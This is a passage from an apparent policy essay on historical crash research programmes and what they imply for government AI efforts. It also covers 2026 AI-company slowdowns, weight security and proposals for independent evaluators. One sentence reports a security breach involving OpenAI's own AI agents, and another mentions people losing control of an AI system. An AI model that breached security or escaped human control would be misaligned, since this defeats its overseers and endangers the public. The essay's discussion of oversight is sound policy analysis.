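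Training a scientist takes years, so a sudden increase in research money mostly goes to people who are already scientists. Austan Goolsbee (1998) analysed American survey data on pay in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* and found that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, so a good part of any increase bought the same work at a higher price. Goolsbee estimated that studies that ignored this effect might have overstated the benefits of government research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

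Suppose a government raises research spending by 10 percent and scientists' pay rises by 4 percent as a result. The government gets only about 6 percent more research. Companies that receive none of the money must also pay their own scientists 4 percent more, so a company with a fixed budget will have to employ fewer of them. The official accounts would show the 10 percent increase in spending but not these losses.

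Higher pay attracts students to the field, but they take years to qualify, and a crash programme may be over before they do. Sustained funding leaves time for the supply of scientists to grow.

The danger of suddenly ending rapid growth in funding became clear in American medical research. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from about $14 billion to about $27 billion a year. Universities built laboratories and hired researchers whose salaries depended on future grants. Then the growth stopped, and for the next few years the budget didn't keep up with the rising cost of research. The share of applications for NIH research grants that succeeded fell from about three in ten during the doubling to about two in ten by 2006.

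A hypothetical agency shows why the squeeze can be so sharp even without a cut. It funds 100 four-year grants at a time, so 25 end and 25 begin each year. Its budget then doubles over five years at a steady rate. In the fifth year it can award 66 new grants, using both new money and money from grants that have ended. In the sixth year the budget stays level, but the agency is still paying for most of the grants it made during the boom, so it can award only 42 new ones. That is a fall of more than a third, just as the researchers the boom attracted are applying. If the budget had taken ten years to double, new grants would have fallen from 56 to 44.

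Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the rise and sudden slowdown in NIH funding caused serious problems, particularly for younger researchers. Established scientists already had laboratories and could cite earlier results in their applications, while younger ones were competing for their first large grants. Freeman and Van Reenen thought this was especially wasteful because research also trains the people who do it, and young scientists have more years to use what they learn. They wanted funding agencies to give more weight to younger applicants.

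The doubling of the NIH's budget still paid for a great deal of medical research, and nothing in this evidence suggests that the budget should have stayed at its 1998 level. The trouble came from the speed of the increase and the lack of a plan for what would follow. Crash programmes are even more exposed to this problem because they are meant to end. The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and American energy research rose rapidly and then fell rapidly.

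A government that starts a crash programme could reduce the damage by deciding in advance how to wind it down. It could promise researchers several years of support beyond the deadline and pay for new training places from the start. Both measures would raise the programme's cost. In AI, where companies already compete hard for experienced researchers, the government would also need to consider which projects its new staff would be leaving.

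## What haste costs in accidents, secrecy and clean-up

Haste can also kill people. Slow programmes have accidents too, so the schedule is to blame only if people skipped a step to save time and that step would have prevented the accident. Official inquiries rarely establish this. They usually explain which part failed and which rules people broke, and later writers connect the accident to the deadline.

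### The launch-pad explosion of 1960

In October 1960 the Soviet Union was preparing to test the R-16, a new intercontinental missile, at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and eyewitness accounts. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the chief designer, wanted a successful launch before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

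On 23 October the launch crew loaded the rocket with corrosive propellants that ignite when they meet. A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes and let propellant into the fuel lines, so the rocket could stay on the pad for only two more days. The crew had no procedure for draining the rocket, and draining it would have made it useless for another attempt. The general who ran the test range later claimed that his team proposed removing the rocket anyway and that managers refused.

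Technicians carried on, doing several jobs at once around a fuelled rocket. Earlier tests had left a switch in the wrong position. The rocket's batteries were already on when someone reset it, and this sent a signal that started the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the fuel tank below. About 250 people were near the rocket, although safety rules required most of them to leave. Nedelin had been sitting within 20 metres of it. The explosion killed him and at least 91 others.

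The investigating commission found a design fault in the control system. It also concluded that the fire would not have started if technicians had reset the switch before turning on the power, and criticised managers for overconfidence and for making decisions without thorough analysis. The evidence linking the fire to the deadline comes mainly from witnesses, who remembered the Kremlin calling that day to ask when the missile would fly. This link is convincing because managers with more time could have written off one rocket. But sending the onlookers away would have caused no delay. They stayed because nobody felt able to enforce the rules on a marshal.

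### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal in Florida. Their cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in those conditions. Pressure from the fire held the inner hatch shut. The review board, whose conclusions are reproduced in NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, judged that an electrical arc was the most probable cause, but investigators never identified the source for certain.

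No fire or medical team was standing by, because neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised the test as hazardous. According to *Moonport*, a NASA history of the launch site, the site's safety office saw this failure as the key finding, since a test recognised as hazardous would normally have had emergency procedures.

The board found many signs of rushed work. The contractor had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers ordered another 623 after delivery. Test staff received 209 pages of revised instructions the evening before the fire, but the board concluded that this late revision had not contributed to the accident. It blamed poor management and coordination for the slow response to changing requirements, and did not name the schedule as a cause.

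A Senate committee, quoted in NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, offered a different explanation. It concluded that years of testing and flying spacecraft with pure oxygen without a fire had led to "overconfidence and complacency" at NASA. That could happen in a slow programme too. The journalist Eric Bergaust later accused NASA of putting speed above safety, and *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, replies that schedules were not the whole story. More time would probably have improved the wiring, but it might not have made anyone question the use of pure oxygen.

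### Soyuz 1

In March 1967 Nikolai Kamanin, who ran Soviet cosmonaut training, told a Polish radio station that the Apollo crew had died because of unnecessary haste, and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. Six weeks later Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft failed.

The space historian Asif Siddiqi recounts in The Space Review's *Fifty years later* that three uncrewed Soyuz test flights had all gone badly. One spacecraft blew up before it could land, another was lost when its rocket destroyed the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers still recommended going straight to a crewed flight. Nine days before launch, technical managers reported at least 101 faults in Komarov's spacecraft and the spacecraft due to dock with it.

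The official investigation found that the main parachute had jammed. When its container opened high in the atmosphere, the air pressure in the cabin squeezed the container's walls inwards, and the small parachute was too weak to pull the main one out. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small one, and Komarov hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

None of the earlier flights could have revealed this. Two never reached a normal landing, and the hole in the third spacecraft equalised the pressure that would have caused the jam. Soyuz 1 is the clearest case of the three because one more full test flight would probably have exposed the fault, though at least four drop tests had missed it. Some engineers believed a different explanation, that factory workers had left the containers uncovered while hardening the heat shield in an oven, which made the insides rough and sticky. On either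 account, the second spacecraft had the same defect. Its crew survived because managers cancelled their launch after a solar panel on Komarov's spacecraft failed to open.

The investigators explained why the parachute failed, while Siddiqi, in The Space Review, blames political pressure, the coming anniversaries and a system that overruled people who objected. Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, agreed in 1990 that superiors had never let his staff work in peace, but denied that this caused mistakes, because no supervisor would have approved a system he doubted. Mishin was defending his own decision, but he had a point about the parachutes, since even the people who opposed the launch had not suspected them.

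### Were slower programmes safer?

There was no unhurried Moon programme to compare with the hurried ones, so the effect of haste on accidents has to be judged from other projects. The American X-15 rocket aircraft made 199 flights over nine years, and one pilot died, in 1967. In January 1961 an accident at a small US Army reactor in Idaho, designed to power remote bases, killed its three operators, although nobody had been racing to finish it. By contrast, NASA flew ten Gemini crews in twenty months at the height of the space race, and all of them returned alive.

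These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If each of the eleven crewed Apollo flights had had a 5 percent chance of killing its crew, there would still have been a 57 percent chance that every crew came home, as they all did. The case against haste therefore depends on the details of each accident, and it is much stronger for Soyuz 1 than for Apollo 1.

Defenders of crash programmes can also point out that Apollo recovered. NASA flew no crews for more than twenty months. It built a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and added nitrogen to the cabin air for launch. NASA had the money for these changes and a central office to impose them, and it still met Kennedy's deadline.

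The Soviet Union recovered too, with less money. Its engineers redesigned the parachute container, and Soyuz crews began flying again in October 1968, the same month as Apollo crews. In 1971 a leaking valve killed three more cosmonauts. These accidents killed a few people and left wreckage to examine, and both countries could stop flying while they made repairs. A government could hope to recover from many AI accidents in the same way, but it could not count on doing so if people lost control of the system itself.

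### Hanford and Mayak

The factories that made plutonium did slower damage. At Hanford, in Washington State, workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which left a highly radioactive liquid. Stainless steel, which would have resisted the acid, was scarce during the war, so engineers neutralised the waste with alkali and stored it in concrete tanks lined with ordinary steel. The alkali increased the volume of waste and produced a sludge that is hard to remove. The designers thought of the tanks as temporary, so they gave them a single steel lining and an expected life of a few decades.

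Hanford also saved time by processing fuel early, because in 1945 the project wanted plutonium as soon as possible. Fresh fuel contains iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 40 days would have cut the amount to one thirty-second. The iodine went up the chimneys, settled on pasture and got into milk. Most of the iodine Hanford ever released had escaped by the end of 1947. A later federally funded study found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, so the harm to health is uncertain.

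GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* puts the tank waste remaining at Hanford at about 55 million gallons, in 177 tanks. By 2025 the Department of Energy had spent $65 billion on the clean-up, and it estimated that year that finishing would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. It expected active work to last until 2086, eight years longer than it had expected in 2022. Its 2027 budget request gives a completion date between 2086 and 2100, according to Exchange Monitor's *Final SRS, Hanford cleanups remain far into future*. Schwartz's 1998 total allowed only about $300 billion, in 1996 dollars, for every American site and the old weapons together.

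Wartime haste accounts for only part of this. A slower wartime project would also have left radioactive waste, and most of Hanford's waste dates from after the war, because the site kept producing plutonium until the late 1980s. Engineers chose single-lined tanks as a temporary method because of the war, but their successors kept building them until 1964, long after the emergency had ended.

After the war, the Soviet Union hurried to match the American bomb and built a plutonium factory, Mayak, in the Urals. From 1949 Mayak poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers drank from. In September 1957 the cooling failed in one of its storage tanks, and the waste dried out and exploded. The explosion spread radioactive material along a strip about 300 kilometres long, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people. Haste accounts for the dumping better than for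 the explosion, which happened eight years after the first Soviet bomb and had more to do with poor maintenance.

The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989. The CIA had learned of it decades earlier and also kept quiet, so engineers elsewhere who were storing similar waste had no chance to learn from it.

### What secrecy did to the work

Secrecy also made the 1960 launch-pad disaster worse. Officials at first refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the authorities advised other victims' families to tell the same story. The secrecy did little to deceive the rival, since information about the explosion was public by December, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*. The Soviet press did not describe the explosion until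 1989.

In the Manhattan Project, Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without knowing what it was for, and did not realise that too much of it in one place, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. The plant became safer only after Los Alamos insisted on telling them. Feynman also supervised young soldiers who did calculations on punched-card machines. They had solved three problems in nine months. Once he got permission to tell them they were helping to build a bomb, they improved their methods and solved nine in three months. This is one man's recollection, and the soldiers were also gaining experience, but it suggests that secrecy can slow the programme it protects.

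Secrecy also limited who could argue about the programme's aims. In 1942 a few physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton recalled thinking that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made" (quoted in *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, Common Dreams). Calculations soon convinced the physicists that there was no such danger. They seem to have been right, but they were deciding for everyone else, and no outsider could check their work. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan. The Army classified it, and President Truman probably never saw it.

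Wartime secrecy lasted into peacetime. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The following January, after a mostly secret debate, Truman decided to go ahead. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. Any adviser who watched the case could see that disagreeing might end a career. The government annulled the decision in 2022.

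### Did secrecy protect the lead?

Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union got much of what it needed to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested four years later, was close to a copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Supporters of secrecy can still reply that openness would have helped Germany during the war and the Soviet Union after it.

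The secrecy may still have been of some use. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos talk fairly freely across departments, and Fuchs spied so successfully there. Tighter compartments might have stopped some of what he passed on while slowing work on the bomb. In 1946 Congress extended the secrecy to an ally, cutting Britain off from most American nuclear research although British scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain did not test its own until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

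A shortage of uranium and of factories to process it slowed the Soviet bomb programme most, and stolen drawings could not supply either. An AI model is easier to steal in one respect, because its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are a computer file that a thief with enough chips could run immediately. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger than the case for guarding bomb designs was, but it gives no reason to hide the results of safety tests or to keep outsiders from criticising how a company runs them.

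### AI companies under competition

AI companies were already racing in 2026, without a national programme. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 of their employees wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Some did slow down briefly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused training after a security breach that month involving its own AI agents (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic also slowed some of its work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the whole industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. In October, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, *I take responsibility*,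 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it. On 30 November he announced a longer list of measures. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

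Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had recently found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work achieves about as much as three months did a year earlier.

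Forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought the effect on danger would be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The two views are compatible, because a company that postpones one training run can lose sales and prestige while its researchers keep working, and they may start the run with better methods.

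A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. The table compares Lifland's median estimates with those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's forecasting model. Lifland assumes that the waits continue while AI increasingly automates its own development.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
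| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Fully automated AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

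Even the longer waits gain only months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, and Lifland's are very uncertain. They also measure only the time gained. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth far more than the two or three days gained.

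Critics wanted much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) complains that the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of staying at the front and setting an example. He argues that other companies may copy its precautions but will also race harder to keep up with it.

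Competition has not removed all caution. Anthropic gave up some time although no law or accident forced it to. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have punished it, though they may have had other reasons to buy. But the time it gave up was short compared with a lead of a few months, which is roughly what one would expect from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues for a company with rivals close behind. Amodei still thinks that stopping development would be neither possible nor desirable.

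Outsiders also can't easily tell how real a voluntary pause is. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks on other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wants Congress to require independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as its staff. They would be a more dependable check, because they could find out what a company's chips were doing during a pause without publishing anything that a rival could use.

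## What is left when the race is over

A crash programme might be worth its costs if it left a country with knowledge, skilled people and industries that stayed useful for decades. Many Americans credit the Second World War with building up their electronics industry, and Apollo with a long list of inventions. Economists have recently tested both beliefs against detailed records and found large, lasting effects from wartime research but much smaller ones from the space race.

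### How the wartime research office worked

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), Vannevar Bush's wartime agency, funded the early work on nuclear fission and handed it to the Army in May 1943. It also worked on radar, rockets, penicillin and dozens of other problems. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) argues that OSRD is sometimes a better guide for modern research programmes than the Manhattan Project.

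The office grew out of a committee that Bush proposed to President Roosevelt on a single page in June 1940. The committee started with eight members and no other staff. Its budget was $6.2 million in the first year and $142.5 million two years later. In total, the office spent about $536 million, roughly a quarter of what the Manhattan Project cost.

Ideas for weapons research came from the office's own scientists, the armed forces and Allied governments. A specialist section turned each idea into a plan with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. A committee voted on the plans every week, and Bush made the final decision. He insisted that a project should help win the current war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter in later wars. The office paid for little basic research because the results would usually have come too late. For medical research,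 laboratories sent in their own proposals and outside specialists gave each one a letter grade, which was a new way to award research money at the time.

The office did almost none of the research itself. In the summer of 1940 its founders surveyed the laboratories and staff of American universities, and they chose contractors from that list throughout the war. They wanted good work quickly and did not try to spread the money around. MIT received 23 percent of it, nearly all for radar, and ten states received about 90 percent.

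Each contract specified a problem and a date for the final report, and the researchers chose the method. Contracts usually ran for a short period, such as six months, and the office renewed them if the work was going well. Most contractors started work weeks or months before they signed anything. Several companies refused the first version of the contract because it let the government decide who would own their inventions. The office then let many companies keep their patents if they gave the government a free licence for military use. It normally kept control of the patents when the government had paid for a whole laboratory, as it had for radar.

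Bush's staff also helped put inventions into use. The radar laboratory at MIT grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. Manufacturers sent engineers there to learn how to build the equipment, and the laboratory sent scientists to military bases to help install it and train the operators.

Some of the results were most useful after the war. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds against malaria in animals. One product of this work, chloroquine, came too late for the troops, who took an older drug, but it transformed malaria treatment in the following decades. An expensive attempt to synthesize penicillin failed, while companies learned to grow the natural kind in huge quantities. Chemists used what they had learned from the failed attempt to develop new penicillins in the 1950s. MIT's radar researchers published their work in 28 volumes, so engineers who had never worked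 on a military project could use it.

The government closed the office at the end of 1947. By then the Atomic Energy Commission had taken over nuclear research, the NIH had inherited the medical work, and the armed forces were running their own weapons research. Many of the researchers could therefore continue with a new sponsor.

### What happened where the office spent its money

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, looked for the office's long-run effects in patent records. They identified 3,137 patented inventions that it had funded, and divided American patents into "clusters", each covering one field of technology in one county. An example is communications technology in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they worked out what share of the patents filed between 1941 and 1948 came from the office's money. They then estimated this equation for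 the years 1930 to 1970:

log(patents) = βₜ × log(wartime share) + a constant for each cluster + a constant for each year

The cluster constants remove permanent differences, such as Boston having more inventors than most places, and the year constants remove national ups and downs. The remaining term, βₜ, measures how much further ahead the heavily funded clusters were in year t than they had been in 1930. If Bush's staff had picked places that were already growing faster, βₜ would have risen during the 1930s. It stayed close to zero until 1940, jumped during the war, dipped when the war ended, and then climbed for more than twenty years.

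By 1970, a cluster with twice the wartime share of another was filing about 30 percent more patents a year, relative to their starting levels. The most heavily funded clusters were filing 40 to 50 percent more than clusters with no wartime funding. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back afterwards, but by 1965 they had reached more than ten times their pre-war level.

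Attributing these gaps to the wartime money assumes that the clusters would otherwise have kept growing at the same pace. Gross and Sampat think this is reasonable because the office set its priorities by military need and hardly anyone considered peacetime sales. The flat trend in the 1930s supports them, but it can't rule out that electronics was about to take off anyway in places with many physicists. The whole effect comes from the 5 percent of counties that already had the most patents in the 1930s, so the money strengthened existing centres of invention rather than creating new ones.

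The growth after the war did not depend on continued government funding. The effect was about as large in clusters that later received little federal research money as in those that received a lot, and about twice as large in places with a leading university. New companies started, and others moved in from different places or fields. Neither the office's own contractors nor inventions that built directly on wartime patents accounted for most of the growth. Once an area has enough specialists, suppliers and employers in one line of work, it tends to attract more of them.

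Jobs followed a similar pattern. Gross and Sampat found that in 1980, employment in electrical and electronic manufacturing was roughly 90 percent higher in the industries and counties where the office had funded related inventions. This evidence is weaker than the patent evidence because they had no prewar employment figures for comparison.

Neither result alone shows that the country gained. If 100 engineers move from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two states grows by 200, but the country has no more engineers than before. Gross and Sampat found signs that research moved in this way, since lightly funded clusters declined after the war, so they also compared the United States with Britain and France. In the most heavily funded fields, patenting grew over 50 percent more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. This suggests a real national gain, although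 Britain and France came out of the war much poorer and may have fallen furthest behind in expensive new fields like electronics.

These findings cast doubt on Bush's claim that basic research deserves most of the government's support, because his own office paid mainly for applied work and still had large lasting effects. But they offer little support for a programme with a single goal, because the office worked on many problems at once, and several of them, such as radar, advanced methods that other industries could use. The office also started when the federal government paid for very little outside research except in agriculture, so there was much to gain. Gross and Sampat doubt that the results apply directly to today's larger and more international research system.

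### What the space race did for manufacturing

Apollo is harder to study because NASA gave its contracts to companies that were already good at the work and might have grown quickly anyway. Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, got around this problem with declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. Soviet engineers had to solve many of the same problems, but they had no reason to consider which American counties were strong in which industries.

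Kantor and Whalley (2023) describe the method in an earlier version of the study. They compared the technical words in the CIA reports with those in American patents from before 1958. If an industry's patents in a county matched the reports more closely than the median, they counted that industry in that county as having high space capability. They then followed manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

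The study makes three comparisons at once: between the years before and after the space race began, between places with high and low capability, and between space industries (transport equipment and electronics) and other industries. Suppose that after 1958 space industries grew by 60 percent in high-capability places and 30 percent elsewhere, while other industries grew by 20 percent everywhere. Space industries then outgrew other industries by 40 percentage points in high-capability places and by 10 elsewhere. The difference, 30 points, is the estimated effect of the space race. Neither a national boom in electronics nor a local boom in every industry would produce this difference, because the first would raise growth in both groups of places and the second would help other industries as well as space industries.

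Employment, capital and output at the companies that benefited from NASA's money rose by 35 to 50 percent compared with other places and industries. But Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, reports that each dollar of space spending raised local output by only about 30 cents. The usual estimate for government spending is 60 to 80 cents. Some inventors moved to the places that NASA favoured, but too few to make the national effect very different from the local one.

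Kantor and Whalley also found that the companies hired more people and made more, but saw little sign that they got much more out of each worker and machine. Other industries in the same counties did not gain noticeably, and neither did neighbouring counties. The effects were not much larger even in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both economists, Kantor attributes the result to NASA mostly combining existing ideas and developing them faster. Some of what NASA paid for, such as the very difficult skill of building a Moon lander, also had few other uses. The size of the programme may have mattered too. If it drew on engineers who were already busy, part of NASA's spending replaced other production, much as Goolsbee found that part of federal research spending goes into higher pay.

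The study probably misses some of the benefits. It covers manufacturing and leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its grants to universities and any gains abroad. It also compares places, so it cannot easily detect an improvement that helped every part of the country equally. Whalley thinks people should judge Apollo mainly by how much they value landing on the Moon. That seems right, and it means a government can't justify a similar programme just by pointing to inventions it may produce.

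### The first customers for computer chips

The integrated circuit, or chip, which puts many electronic parts on one piece of silicon, is the best candidate for a benefit that spread everywhere. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented it in 1958 and 1959 without a government contract for the purpose. The first chips cost far more than the separate parts they replaced, so makers of ordinary computers had little reason to buy them. Apollo's guidance computer and the Minuteman II missile needed small, light and reliable electronics, and their managers were willing to pay the higher price.

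According to Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, these two programmes used more than 95 percent of the chips made in 1965. That figure is probably too high, because John Tilton's 1971 history of the industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, gives a lower share for the whole government that year.

| Year | Average price of a chip | Government share of the market |
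|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1963 | $31.60 | 94% |
| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

The government was the main customer for chips for the first few years. Manufacturers used its orders to learn how to make chips with fewer faults, and the price fell by 95 percent in six years. Private buyers then took over most of the market. Companies deserve part of the credit, since Fairchild began selling some chips to commercial customers below cost in 1964, hoping that larger sales would bring its own costs down.

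Nobody can say how much later cheap chips would have arrived without Apollo and Minuteman. The delay might have been only a few years, because the inventors already had commercial uses in mind. But chips were so widely useful that even a short delay would have caused a large economic loss. Kantor and Whalley's comparison would hardly capture the benefit of avoiding that delay, because a factory in a county with no NASA contracts could buy the same cheap chips.

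The government helped the chip industry by buying chips before they were good enough for anyone else. Two crash programmes provided this early demand almost by accident. Clean energy lacked such early buyers, as Mowery and colleagues pointed out. The chips that AI developers use already have a huge commercial market, so another large government order would lower prices much less.

### What happened to NASA

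NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first Moon landing, because engineers had finished much of the design and construction. The table combines Kantor and Whalley's figures with the federal government's historical budget tables. It covers all of NASA, so the shares are higher than those for Apollo alone.

| Budget year | NASA spending (dollars of the time) | Share of federal spending |
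|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1968 | $4.7 billion | 2.7% |
| 1970 | $3.8 billion | 1.9% |
| 1972 | $3.4 billion | 1.5% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

Prices rose by about two thirds between 1966 and 1975, and by the end of that period NASA's money bought only about a third as much as at the peak. NASA and its contractors employed more than 400,000 people at the peak and about 52,000 by 1988. Most of the people who left had worked for contractors, whose share of the workforce fell from more than 90 percent to 56 percent.

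NASA's plans shrank too. In 1969 a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed building a space station and a Moon base, and sending people to Mars as early as the 1980s. President Nixon approved only the space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft that could not travel beyond Earth orbit. NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings in 1970 and stopped making its Moon rocket. It used one of the remaining rockets to launch a small space station, Skylab, and put others on display. After 1975 no American flew in space for nearly six years.

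Some of the knowledge disappeared with the workforce. In 2013 a team of young NASA engineers took apart one of the Moon rocket's engines to find out how it worked. They had the original drawings, but the people who built the engines had made many small adjustments by hand, and the drawings didn't show them all.

The cuts may have been reasonable, since the United States had done what Kennedy promised and many voters had other priorities. But once a programme built around one goal reaches it, its supporters have little left to argue for. Bush's office also closed when its emergency was over. Its researchers were better placed because they worked mainly for universities and companies with other work to do, and several agencies wanted to continue the research.

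### The return on steady public research

*The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, estimates what the whole country gains from public research. They had to account for the fact that a government may spend more on research because the economy is growing, which would make the growth look like a result of the research.

They went through the history of research funding at five federal agencies since the Second World War: the Defense Department, NASA, the NIH, the National Science Foundation, and the Energy Department with its predecessors. They looked for the reason behind each large change in the money Congress voted. They set aside changes that responded to the state of the economy and kept those with other causes, such as the alarm over Sputnik. Then they tracked business productivity over the following fifteen years.

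Fieldhouse and Mertens found that productivity changed little at first after an increase in non-defence research funding. It began to rise clearly after about eight years and was still higher after fifteen. Patents and other signs of new technology also increased. The first version of their paper put the return at 150 to 300 percent, and a later one at 140 to 210 percent. They think that government research accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

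The return is this high because the stock of knowledge from past research, valued at what it cost, is small compared with the economy that uses it. Suppose that businesses produce $100 a year, that the stock of public non-defence research is worth $7, and that a 1 percent larger stock raises output by 0.12 percent. These numbers are close to those Fieldhouse and Mertens use. Adding 1 percent to the stock costs 7 cents and eventually raises output by 12 cents a year, so each dollar brings in about $1.70 a year, a return of roughly 170 percent. The delay makes the return less valuable, but not by enough to change the conclusion. At an interest rate of 7 percent, $1.70 received in ten years is worth about 86 cents today, and the benefit would continue for some years after that.

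Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear rise in productivity after increases in defence research. This may be because much of the money goes on developing particular weapons and secrecy keeps other people from using the results. Defence research may still help the economy. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across rich countries and used defence budgets to isolate the effect of public money. When government research funding in an industry rose by 10 percent, companies' own research spending rose by 5 or 6 percent, and productivity grew faster.

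Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as non-defence, so their high average return includes a programme in which Kantor and Whalley found few wider benefits. Medical and general scientific research may have had returns high enough to raise the average, or the space race may have had benefits spread across the whole country, which would appear in national figures but not in comparisons between counties. The national figures are also limited, because they contain only a few very large changes in funding. Research money surged after Sputnik and fell in the late 1960s, and productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, but oil prices also quadrupled in 1973–74. It is hard to be sure how much the funding cuts and the oil prices each contributed to the slowdown.

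### Why the next dollar for AI may be different

A return of 170 percent may not hold for a new AI budget, because the estimate covers a mixture of research over about seventy years. Much of that research was in medicine, space and energy, and a good deal of it was work that no company would have paid for. If companies would have done four fifths of a publicly funded AI project anyway, each public dollar buys only 20 cents' worth of additional research, and the return falls from 170 percent to 34 percent. That would still be a good investment, but many other uses of government money might be better. For AI research that companies neglect, the original figure could be too low.

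A government bidding against several of the world's richest companies for AI researchers and advanced chips would push up the price of both, and nothing in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data resembles that situation. A secret programme would also be more like defence research, where they found no clear gain, than like NIH research.

If public research still takes eight years or more to affect productivity, money spent in 2027 would do little for the economy before 2035. A government that expects AGI well before then can't rely on ordinary research grants to win the race. AI systems that do much of the research themselves might shorten the delay, but no one can tell from the post-war record by how much.

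Productivity figures also leave out most of what governments hope to get from alignment research. If the research prevented a disaster, output would carry on as before, and an economist might find no benefit in the statistics. The figures would also leave out the danger from research that made a disaster more likely. A government has to weigh those risks separately, because even a perfect estimate of past returns would not include them.

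## What governments should fund in AI while companies lead

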